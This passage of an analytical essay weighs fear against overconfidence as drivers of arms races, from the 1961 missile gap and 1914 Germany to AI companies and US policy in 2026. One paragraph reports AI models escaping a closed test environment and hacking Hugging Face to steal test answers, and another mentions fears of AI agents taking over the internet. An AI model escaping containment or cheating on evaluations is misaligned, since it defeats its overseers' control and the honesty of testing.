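Others saw an opportunity in being ahead. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a July 1961 National Security Council meeting at which military and intelligence chiefs presented plans for a surprise nuclear attack. According to the magazine, some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently believed that American missile superiority might be great enough for a successful first strike in late 1963. That would be greed in the experimenters' sense. But McNamara advised Kennedy not to seek the ability to disarm the Soviet Union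 in a first strike, because this was almost certainly impossible and the attempt might provoke an arms race.

In December 1962, Kennedy told his advisers, "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building," according to a tape transcribed in the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962). Yet at the same meeting he worried that the Soviets might overtake the United States, AccessWDUN's *Tapes* (2002) reports.

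The correction had a different effect on the Soviet Union, which really was behind. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. Belfield suggests that Soviet leaders took this as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The Soviet Union then began a large build-up of its own, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

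### Germany and Russia before 1914

Europe's armies were also racing before the First World War. In 1913 Germany approved its largest peacetime increase in troops, and France lengthened military service from two years to three. Russia planned to enlarge its army by about 40% by 1917, and was using French loans to build railways that would carry its troops towards Germany much faster.

The evidence for confidence in 1914 is well known. The German war plan called for defeating France in about six weeks and then turning on Russia. That August, the Kaiser told departing soldiers that they would be home before the leaves fell. Blainey used 1914 as an example of mutual optimism. In 1984 the political scientists Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder blamed the war on a "cult of the offensive", an exaggerated faith in attack that Europe's generals shared. Such faith can also produce fear, because a country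 that believes attackers usually win will not want to wait for its enemy to attack first.

German leaders also left plenty of evidence of fear. Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. In the spring of 1914 he told the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that he didn't know how Germany would cope after that. He wanted to fight while Germany still had a chance. Jagow wrote this account down later, but he made much the same argument about Russia in a letter of July 1914. Germany faced a commitment problem, because no promise Russia made in 1914 would have been binding in 1917.

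Moltke did not expect an easy victory either. Years earlier he had warned the Kaiser that the next war would be long and would exhaust Germany even if it won. The historian Stig Förster has argued from such evidence that the General Staff did not really believe in a short war, and the political scientist Keir Lieber concluded in 2007 that German leaders went to war without illusions. On this reading, they knew their odds were poor but went to war because they expected worse odds later.

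Other historians give fear a smaller role. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders were driven more by ambition than by self-defence. In his view, they wanted to make their country a world power and were willing to accept a European war to achieve this. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across leaders in several capitals, who took risks without grasping where they would lead. If Moltke was so pessimistic, it is also odd that he staked everything on beating France within weeks. He may have seen no other way to win a war on two fronts, or he may have been more hopeful than he admitted.

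Snyder returned to the subject in 2014, noting that all the continental powers thought 1914 was a good year to fight and were pessimistic about waiting. They could hardly all have been right, because a delay that hurt Germany should have helped Russia. Both sides were therefore optimistic about the present and afraid of the future.

A French decision in 1911 shows how the two beliefs interact. During a crisis over Morocco, Prime Minister Joseph Caillaux asked General Joseph Joffre whether France had a 70% chance of beating Germany. Joffre said no, and Caillaux negotiated. Moltke wasn't sure of winning in 1914 either, but Germany expected its position to get worse, while France had good reason to wait because it could expect its Russian ally to grow stronger. The documents suggest that fear of a stronger Russia by 1917 affected Germany's timing, whatever its larger aims were. Lieber thinks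 they included dominating Europe.

Germany's hopes of a quick victory ended at the Marne in September 1914. In November Moltke's successor, Erich von Falkenhayn, told the chancellor that Germany could not defeat all its enemies together and should seek a separate peace with one of them. The war lasted another four years. Nobody ever learned whether the fear of Russia was justified. The Russian army fell apart in 1917 under the strain of the war, so its collapse is weak evidence of how strong it would have been after three more years of peace.

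### Were these races typical?

Belfield calls the Manhattan Project and the missile build-up mistaken races. In both, well-meaning people became convinced that they were racing a totalitarian enemy, and their work mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. He guesses that atomic bombs arrived perhaps a decade early and large ICBM forces about five years early, though nobody can check what would have happened otherwise.

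He adds two more examples. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had 30 of the bomber model in question in 1956 and built only 93 in total. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the United States was secretly running one too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), which Belfield co-wrote, applies to such mistakes the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming", meaning a build-up that fits badly with the dangers a state really faces.

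In all four cases, the racers overrated their rivals, which is nearly the opposite of overconfidence about winning. This would be strong evidence that fear drives arms races if the cases were a fair sample, but Belfield picked them as cautionary tales. When a reader objected, he agreed that the cases could not show how common such mistakes are. He also mentions underestimates of rivals. American analysts expected the Soviets to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. Before 1914, Britain may have judged the German battleship programme correctly and raced anyway.

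Archives may also make fear look more common than it was. An official who wants money for weapons has good reason to write about the enemy's strength and little reason to record that victory looks easy. The Air Force's high missile estimates could reflect real alarm, a wish for more missiles, or both.

Missiles were also much easier to count than AI capabilities are to measure. An ICBM in 1961 needed a large launch site, and once analysts had photographs of enough sites, most of them could agree on roughly how many missiles there were. Analysts would learn much less from photographs of data centres, because two AI developers with the same number of chips may have very different capabilities. A mistaken belief about who is ahead could therefore last longer in an AI race than belief in the missile gap did, whether it makes a developer afraid or overconfident.

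## What drives AI companies to race?

Much of the evidence about AI companies comes from public essays, interviews and petitions by their leaders and staff. They produced an unusual amount of it in 2026, when the heads of several companies asked for a slowdown while their companies kept racing. Historians of the missile race, by contrast, can compare what American officials said in public with what they wrote in secret.

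### The calls for a slowdown

In January 2026 Amodei thought nobody could slow AI down. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he already saw AI as a threat to humanity's existence but argued that autocracies would keep developing it if democracies held back. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei's January essay as a commitment to racing. By June, Anthropic was calling for a globally coordinated way to pause.

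In July, OpenAI revealed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. They had reached the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported. A week later, employees of the leading companies published their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter.

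The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's help, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI, which had helped word the letter, placed the need for a slowdown "at some point in the future" in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

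In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed with him in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds advanced models, replied "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call.

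Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet.

Both of Amodei's reasons are about danger. They fit the stag hunt quite well, in which the danger of racing makes an actor willing to hold back if its rival does too. Amodei did not write that he trusted his rivals more, or that Anthropic's chances of winning had fallen.

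He also had a reason for going fast besides competition. He writes that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. On this account, Anthropic would have had little reason to slow down in 2023 even if every rival had offered to slow down too.

Amodei made more detailed proposals in November. He called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, along with limits on how fast AI can improve itself. One limit is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

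### What does it cost to support a slowdown?

A company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race. It should ask for a binding agreement and keep racing until it gets one.

In November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This doesn't show that Amodei was insincere. METR was describing October, only weeks after his essay, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, one of the things he had warned about. But outsiders would have seen the same acceleration if the company had no intention of slowing down.

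Supporting a joint slowdown also required little sacrifice. Most of Amodei's plan depended on other companies and on governments, and President Trump rejected the idea within two days. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) points out that Musk gave up nothing with his three words of support, and that neither he nor Altman had defended the plan since Trump attacked it. Musk had previously signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and he founded xAI that same year.

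A slowdown might even be good for business. Karpf notes that Anthropic was beating OpenAI when Amodei called for one, and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. If everyone slows down together, the company in front is likely to stay there. Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. A company that is about to sell shares might well prefer that everyone spend less on the race.

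Baliga and Sjöström's model gives another reason for caution. In it, the toughest countries call themselves doves, just as the most peaceful ones do, so we should expect both to praise restraint.

Someone who thinks the race is dangerous may sincerely support a joint slowdown while being far too sure of winning. In the worked example, once racing had a downside, even an actor certain of victory preferred mutual restraint, so it would vote for a slowdown.

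Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Coxon gave up a career, so his alarm was probably sincere, but he was explaining why he would not race rather than why others do. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals did the same, and OpenAI followed. This means giving up some privacy and perhaps some speed, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model.

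Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about selling shares. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), complains that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (its first sale of shares to the public). Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's choice looks like the larger sacrifice, but companies delay share sales for many reasons, and the money raised can pay for safety research as well as faster development.

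Altman wrote that AI would still advance rapidly but should move more slowly than it could, and that measures such as monitoring "have significant costs". He also wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as ABC News reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He evidently thinks such pressure exists, but he did not say how much of OpenAI's speed it explains.

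### Do they really want to slow down?

Holden Karnofsky thinks that fear of falling behind explains almost none of the racing between AI companies. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In July 2025, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he found it "really weird" to describe AI as a coordination problem, in which everyone would like to go slowly but nobody dares to.

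Karnofsky thinks too many of the people building AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, or think the stakes are much lower than he does. Others may not care. He imagines someone who sees a 10% chance of destroying the world and a 10% chance of creating the most successful business in history, and thinks, "That's a great deal." He stresses that he doesn't feel that way himself, and says there are probably some people who do, but doesn't name any.

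Karnofsky expected that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to be at the frontier. Wiblin asked whether they might relax a little with one of perhaps five leading competitors gone. Karnofsky replied that AI would progress more slowly, but mostly because fewer people would be working on it.

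Even if everyone who shares his worries left AI development at once, he expected only a slight slowdown, because the remaining companies would take the investors and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown, but he thought the world would be worse off overall without those people in the field.

Karnofsky drew a moral conclusion from this. If everyone secretly wanted to slow down, a company that raced would be like someone who litters on a street that others would gladly have kept clean. He thinks Anthropic is more like someone in the wilderness who fights back against tigers without betraying them. In his view, most developers would race anyway, so they would not hold back if Anthropic did.

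He has a personal interest in this conclusion, because if he is right, Anthropic's critics are wrong to blame it for racing. He is married to Anthropic's president, who is also one of its founders, so he has a large financial stake in the company. This is a reason to check his argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument false. He told Wiblin, "I'm not exactly a neutral party here," and volunteered the conflict of interest before making his case for the company.

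### What a rival's exit would show

Karnofsky predicts that rivals would be delighted if Anthropic quit the race, but this is weaker evidence against fear as a motive than it seems. In a prisoner's dilemma, a racer always gains when its rival holds back, so a company racing out of fear would also welcome Anthropic's exit. It would keep racing because it would still have several other rivals. The table shows what to expect under each motive.

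| Why the company races | Welcomes one rival's exit? | Slows down alone? | Wants a binding slowdown for all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fears falling behind | Yes | No | Yes |
| It overrates its chances but sees the danger | Yes | No | Yes |
| It wants the whole prize, whatever the odds | Yes | No | No |

Karnofsky's explanation differs from the other two only in the last column, so his argument depends on his claim that many developers would refuse to slow down even if everyone else agreed to.

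His imaginary gambler is also neither frightened nor overconfident. He gives himself a modest 10% chance of winning, and he isn't worried about what a victorious rival might do. He simply likes the bet. He is almost certainly less risk-averse than the actors in the worked example, for whom taking everything was worth 3.30 points. They would accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of taking everything only if they thought the end of the world was no worse than being left with 1/2,000 of what they own.

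A company that has given up hope might behave the same way for a different reason. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race towards a likely disaster because staying out would not protect them from it. Unlike the gambler, who would fight a rule that stopped everyone from racing, the resigned firm would welcome one.

### The September statements as a test

The statements of September 2026 allow a rough check on Karnofsky's claim. Wiblin had named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as rivals that might or might not slow down if Anthropic left. Fourteen months later, the heads of all three said they supported a slowdown. If they meant it, either Karnofsky was wrong about the leaders of Anthropic's main competitors or those leaders changed their minds after he spoke. The Hugging Face attack would have given them a good reason to change their minds.

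Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, fits Karnofsky's description much better. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* that he opposed the slowdown and argued that companies have a "strong natural incentive" to make AI safe, because nobody will want an assistant that doesn't do as it is told. *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he would leave safety to each company. If he believes his argument about incentives, he faces no dilemma, because he thinks competition makes AI safer.

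Mark Zuckerberg had an ally in Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Huang's view is weaker evidence of why the companies race, because Nvidia sells them chips and profits from a fast race whoever wins.

Zuckerberg may have had another motive. In *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, Barmann (2026) interprets his position as a reflection of Meta's effort to catch up. A slowdown that kept every company where it was would keep Meta behind its competitors.

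Suppose, for illustration, that a slowdown would leave a laggard with 20% of the gains from AI and a leader with 80%, and that racing has no other downside. A laggard as risk-averse as the actors in the worked example would take its 20% unless it thought its chance of winning the race was above 79%. But investors with only a small part of their savings in a company care mostly about its average return, so they would want it to race if its chance of winning were above 20%. A company that answers to such investors could therefore refuse a slowdown without being afraid or overconfident.

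Drexler argues that half of a vast fortune is nearly as good as all of it, which makes it puzzling that anyone would gamble when a secure share is available. The argument applies to people and perhaps to nations, but less well to a company whose shareholders have diversified their investments. It applies better to a founder with most of his wealth in one company, as is the case for some of the AI companies' leaders.

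Meta also shows that a company doesn't have a single motive. Its chief scientist signed the July letter, and its chief executive opposed a coordinated slowdown in September. These positions don't strictly conflict, because the letter asked only for the means to slow down if necessary. But a rival trying to predict whether Meta would keep to an agreement would want to know which of the two men would decide.

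Karnofsky's explanation and fear of falling behind can both be part of why companies race. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small number of committed builders can push everyone else into an arms race. For example, four AI companies might be ready to slow down but race anyway because a fifth is not. In that case, some developers would never stop voluntarily, as Karnofsky said, but fear of falling behind them would explain why the others race, contrary to his claim that fear explains almost nothing.

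He comes close to accepting this elsewhere in the interview, where he says the only way to be really safe would be to get out of the "race dynamic" and have everyone comply with the same rules. A binding rule is useful whether people don't want to slow down or are afraid to.

### Would they stop if their rivals stopped?

A company that races because it fears falling behind should stop when all its rivals verifiably stop. No leading company has faced that choice, but OpenAI came somewhat closer than usual in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic suspended two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Nolan reported that OpenAI was preparing a new model, GPT-5.6, in the same two months, and that government officials had to make it delay the full release.

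OpenAI evidently did not slow down while Anthropic was unable to sell those two models. But Anthropic could still develop new ones, everyone could expect it to come back, and OpenAI had other competitors. Under those conditions, either fear or ambition would have led a company to press on.

Nobody has offered the companies a guaranteed share of the profits. Amodei's proposals would limit how fast companies move, but they wouldn't divide the profits. Such an offer would have been the strongest test of the companies' motives, and without one we can't tell whether they would accept a secure share.

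A company's speed is another clue to its motives. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants the United States to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, he writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". A company driven only by fear would follow a similar rule and go just fast enough to stay out of danger. A company that kept accelerating despite a long lead would have to want something besides safety from its rivals.

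The rule is hard to apply to Anthropic because its lead may be short. CA23, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, expects the company to have a lead of less than a month when it matters. If Anthropic observed the 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposals while its rivals kept going, a one-month lead would become a deficit of one to two months. A company in that position has good reason to think it can't slow down on its own.

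### Signs of overconfidence

CA23's estimate is also relevant to overconfidence. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, stop and use its lead for alignment research, then finish the job and take some decisive step to secure the world. This plan works only if Anthropic gets there first with time to spare. If its leaders are counting on a lead of several months and will have only a few weeks, they are overconfident about winning by enough for the plan to work.

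Amodei says that Anthropic leads by example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", and denies that it is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and finds that those companies soon take more interest in that practice. He thinks this works better when the company setting the example is ahead, which gives him a reason to want to be first other than fear or profit.

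The aim of setting a good example doesn't fully explain why Anthropic needs to be first. Amodei says in a note that setting an example still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, infers that Anthropic could do so from second place without drawing everyone else into a faster race. He thinks Anthropic's example induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. Amodei could answer that rivals are less likely to copy a company that is losing.

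Karnofsky, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, did not sound especially confident of success. He said that a few years earlier he had doubted whether any company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. In 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing both, but warned that "this may not last". He also thought that if people remained reckless, AI had a roughly even chance of turning out well.

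Companies give investors more optimistic figures, but these are easy to misread. Anthropic has advertised a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning everything customers might one day spend on products of this kind. All the leading companies could quote the same number without contradiction, because none would be claiming the whole market. The figure may be far too high, but quoting it shows optimism about AI rather than about beating a rival.

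Confidence about safety is easier to find. Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", but Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so he thinks it would probably need an international agreement. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take his position because the Race to the Top would be hard to justify if careful engineering were not enough.

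Slight overconfidence about safety can have a large effect on the decision to race. In the worked example, where the penalty for racing is 0.5 points, an actor with even odds of winning needs 85% trust in its rival before it will hold back. If it believes its carefulness cuts the penalty to 0.4, the trust it needs rises to 93%. If it believes the penalty is below 0.3, it will race even if it trusts its rival completely. An actor that overrates its own safety work can therefore choose to race even if it judges its chances of winning correctly.

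### Why companies' explanations are weak evidence

Fear and confidence appeal to different audiences as explanations for racing. To the public, fear sounds more responsible than ambition. A chief executive who says "we have to, because others will" admits no greed and blames the situation. Investors want to hear that the company will win, or at least do well. The same executive may have to make both arguments in the same month, and may believe both.

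Job candidates are also an audience for what AI companies say about racing. Karnofsky says some researchers want to win and would leave for another company if Anthropic slowed down. Amodei says many others join Anthropic because of its responsible practices. A company that hires both kinds has reason to sound both ambitious and worried. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would give rival companies a false idea of what attracts people.

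Karpf concludes that Amodei can't reconcile his moral concerns with his self-interest, however sincere he is. But in September 2026 the two mostly coincided, which makes his motives hard to study. A joint slowdown would have suited a company whether it was frightened, worried or protecting a lead.

Statements against self-interest deserve more weight. Amodei concedes "a real tension" in his strategy, because "being ahead also accelerates the field". He has little reason to make this up, since it supports one of his critics' main arguments. The concession suggests that the head of a leading company knows its success frightens rivals into going faster, and has decided that staying ahead is worth it.

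## Do governments race because they expect to win or because they fear losing?

American officials tend to say both that the United States is winning the AI race with China and that it could easily lose. In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three of President Trump's senior advisers call the race "America's to win" and the opportunity "ours to seize, or to lose". According to an official summary of the plan, the United States leads the world in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models, but its energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid.

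In June 2026 the president and one of those advisers each stressed one half of this message. Trump said that "we are leading China by a lot" (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). David Sacks, who had signed the plan as Trump's AI adviser and had since left that post, put the lead at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). He warned that "we could lose this AI race to China" if Washington made companies get approval for new models, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

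Trump often combines confidence about winning with concern about losing. In July he said that the United States was substantially ahead and was "gonna keep it that way" (IANS, *US Ahead of China in AI*, 2026). In August he said the country was "way ahead" but that he never wanted to underestimate China, and he opposed any regulation that would stifle the industry (Prokerala, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but didn't want to lose America's edge over China "because that would be a national security threat" (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

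### Does a lead that could vanish count as confidence or fear?

Sacks can consistently say both "we're ahead" and "we could lose" because the first is about a race at full speed and the second is about what would happen if only the United States slowed down. Taken at face value, his argument is about fear of falling behind, even if he thinks America's chances are good.

As the worked example showed, high confidence can make this fear stronger. A president who is sure America will win if it keeps going has more to fear from stopping than one who expects a close finish.

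How cautious a country can be without falling behind depends on how long its lead is. The FDA aims to finish an ordinary drug review in about ten months and a priority review in about six. If American developers had to wait ten months while Chinese developers kept going, they would lose all of Sacks's six-to-nine-month lead. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would leave three to seven months of it. But if American companies had to wait before every new generation of models and Chinese companies did not, three 90-day waits would use up even a nine-month lead.

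Sacks's estimate makes his warning plausible, at least for slow reviews. Trump's claim to lead "by a lot" makes the same warning harder to believe, because a country that is far ahead can tolerate some delay. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used this point to argue for racing. In a 2024 passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Officials who boast of a lead but refuse to slow down at all must think that the lead is fragile or that no danger justifies slowing down. Trump has suggested both. He worries about losing the lead, but he also dismisses warnings about AI and has said that winning would help deal with its risks.

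Another worry is that Chinese companies copy American models. In July 2026 the administration was examining whether they had used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Copying could explain why America's lead stays short, but it is a poor reason to think China would overtake America if America slowed down, because companies that depend on copying would then have less to copy.

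US export policy may be better evidence of the government's motives than its speeches are. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, because it has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought China was about to overtake it would be unlikely to help China buy better chips. Supporters usually defend these sales by saying that they earn money and spread American technology without endangering the US lead, which makes sense only to someone who is confident about that lead. But the government hasn't consistently loosened its controls either, since IANS described it as still tightening them in July 2026.

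It is hard to judge whether any of this confidence is excessive, because none of these officials gave odds of finishing first. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that American and Chinese models were "neck-and-neck" in Stanford University's annual AI Index and kept trading places at the top of performance rankings. Given those rankings, "by a lot" looks too optimistic, and even six to nine months may be an overestimate. But the same index gave the United States a significant edge in money, infrastructure and chips, which may matter more to who finishes first than the latest scores do. The officials in Friedman's survey were much too certain of their judgments, which is weak evidence that these officials are too.

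### What do officials think they could lose?

How much a government fears losing also depends on what it thinks the winner will get. The Action Plan's introduction says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and it compares the contest to the space race. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon but was neither conquered nor impoverished as a result. If losing the AI race meant something similar, a country could live with second place. In the worked example, fear alone was not enough to start a race between equals when the loser kept a tenth of the gains and only those who raced bore the cost.

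Other American officials have described a larger prize. Trump's preface to the plan mentions breakthroughs that could "reshape the global balance of power" and calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Klaassen and McDonald write in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that Western leaders have recast competition with China as a winner-takes-all race. Someone who believes this, rightly or not, can fear losing even with poor odds of winning.

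The phrase "losing the race" can therefore mean buying Chinese software or taking orders from Beijing. Johnson's "national security threat" could be anything between the two. Officials have little reason to be more precise, because the vague phrase appeals both to people worried about exports and to people worried about conquest.

### What do ordinary people believe?

Few Americans share their president's confidence. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. It found that 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, while 12% thought the United States was. Even among Republicans and Republican-leaning adults, 30% chose China and 17% chose the United States.

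A poll published earlier the same month seems to contradict this. The British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Wilkins's *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI* reports that 51% of the Americans surveyed said the United States was leading and 24% said China. Dahlkamp reports that most people in Japan, India and Vietnam also put the United States ahead, while the other 11 countries put China ahead.

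The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* overstates the poll results by describing a "clear majority" for China in each of those 11 countries. China was the most popular answer in Mexico, the United Kingdom and Canada, but Wilkins puts its share at 49%, 44% and 40% respectively. Public First did not poll anyone in China, as Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* notes.

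The third poll is a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness. It found that 22% of Americans thought their country was falling behind others in AI and 12% thought it was moving ahead (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 15% were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade (Semafor, *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race*, 2025).

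| Poll of Americans | Subject of the question | US ahead | US behind | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Whether the US is moving ahead of other countries or falling behind | 12% | 22% | 34% keeping pace, 32% unsure |
| Public First, June 2026 | Whether the US or China is leading in AI | 51% | 24% | 25% don't know |
| Pew, June 2026 | Whether the US or China is more advanced in developing AI | 12% | 36% | 18% equal, 33% not sure |

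Pew let people say that the two countries were equally advanced, which must explain some of the difference from Public First, but it can't explain all of it. Even if everyone who told Pew "equal" or "not sure" had chosen the United States instead, China would still have had 36%, compared with 24% in Public First's poll.

The firms may have surveyed different kinds of people, but differences in interest in technology can't explain the gap. Pew found that 16% of chatbot users thought the United States was more advanced, compared with 9% of other people, so even a sample of only chatbot users would have fallen far short of 51%. The wording probably matters more. News reports say Public First asked who is dominant, or ahead in capability and innovation. That may remind people of famous American companies, while the word "developing" may make them think of how fast China is improving. Stanford's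 index had the United States ahead in money and chips and China ahead in patents, publications and robotics, so a well-informed person could defend either answer.

Gallup asked which way the country was moving and where it would stand in ten years. Someone could think that the United States leads today, is losing ground, and may not be first in 2035. Semafor compared the results with 1965, when nearly half of Americans thought their country was ahead of Russia in space. That comparison doesn't show that confidence has collapsed, because the 1965 question was about who was ahead at the time and included only one rival.

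### Does feeling behind make people want to race?

Pew's results don't support the idea that Americans want to lead in AI because they feel behind. If that were right, people who think China is ahead should be the keenest to lead, but the results suggest the opposite. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was more advanced (43% against 30%), but less likely to think it very or extremely important for the United States to lead (34% against 54%). Women differed from men in the same way. These are averages for large groups that disagree about much else, including Trump, so they can't show how the two beliefs are related in individuals.

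Doubts about the country's position did not make people want to drop safety rules either. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI to develop as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Public First found majorities for a pause in nearly every country it polled, according to Flanders-China.

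Weapons are different. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% of Americans in the same Gallup survey supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI, rising to 53% if other nations developed them first. Some people evidently would support building such weapons only if a rival had. But if all of the 39% stayed in favour, nearly three-quarters of the 53% would support the weapons whether or not a rival had built them first.

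RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) compares hope and fear more directly. In spring 2025, researchers asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead in AI, and how concerned they would be if China did. The answers were almost identical, with 37% rating the importance of American leadership ten out of ten and 38% rating their concern about Chinese leadership ten. But people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership and were no more worried about China. The researchers infer that many Americans want to lead to seize AI's opportunities, and that worry about Chinese leadership comes from attitudes to China in general. That is a reasonable reading, but the pattern could also arise because people who like AI both learn more about it and want more of it.

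None of this shows what leaders believe. Officials see intelligence that the public doesn't, and the Action Plan tells agencies to collect more of it on foreign AI projects and to compare how quickly other countries' militaries and intelligence services are adopting AI. Public opinion can still affect leaders who don't share it, as it did when Kennedy took office amid public alarm about a missile gap. But voters who worry about China also want AI safety rules, so a president who followed the polls would regulate AI more strictly than Trump wanted to in the summer of 2026.

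### Is China racing?

American fear is easier to justify if China is racing too. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's public statements and behavior don't clearly suggest it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

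Chinese policy emphasises using AI. The "AI Plus" strategy aims to spread it through manufacturing, agriculture and services, Flanders-China reports. This is only modest evidence of restraint, because the American plan also has a chapter on adoption, and the people who wrote it certainly think they are in a race. China also has its own approach to regulating AI, as Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The proposal may be sincere, but a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that would restrain the leader.

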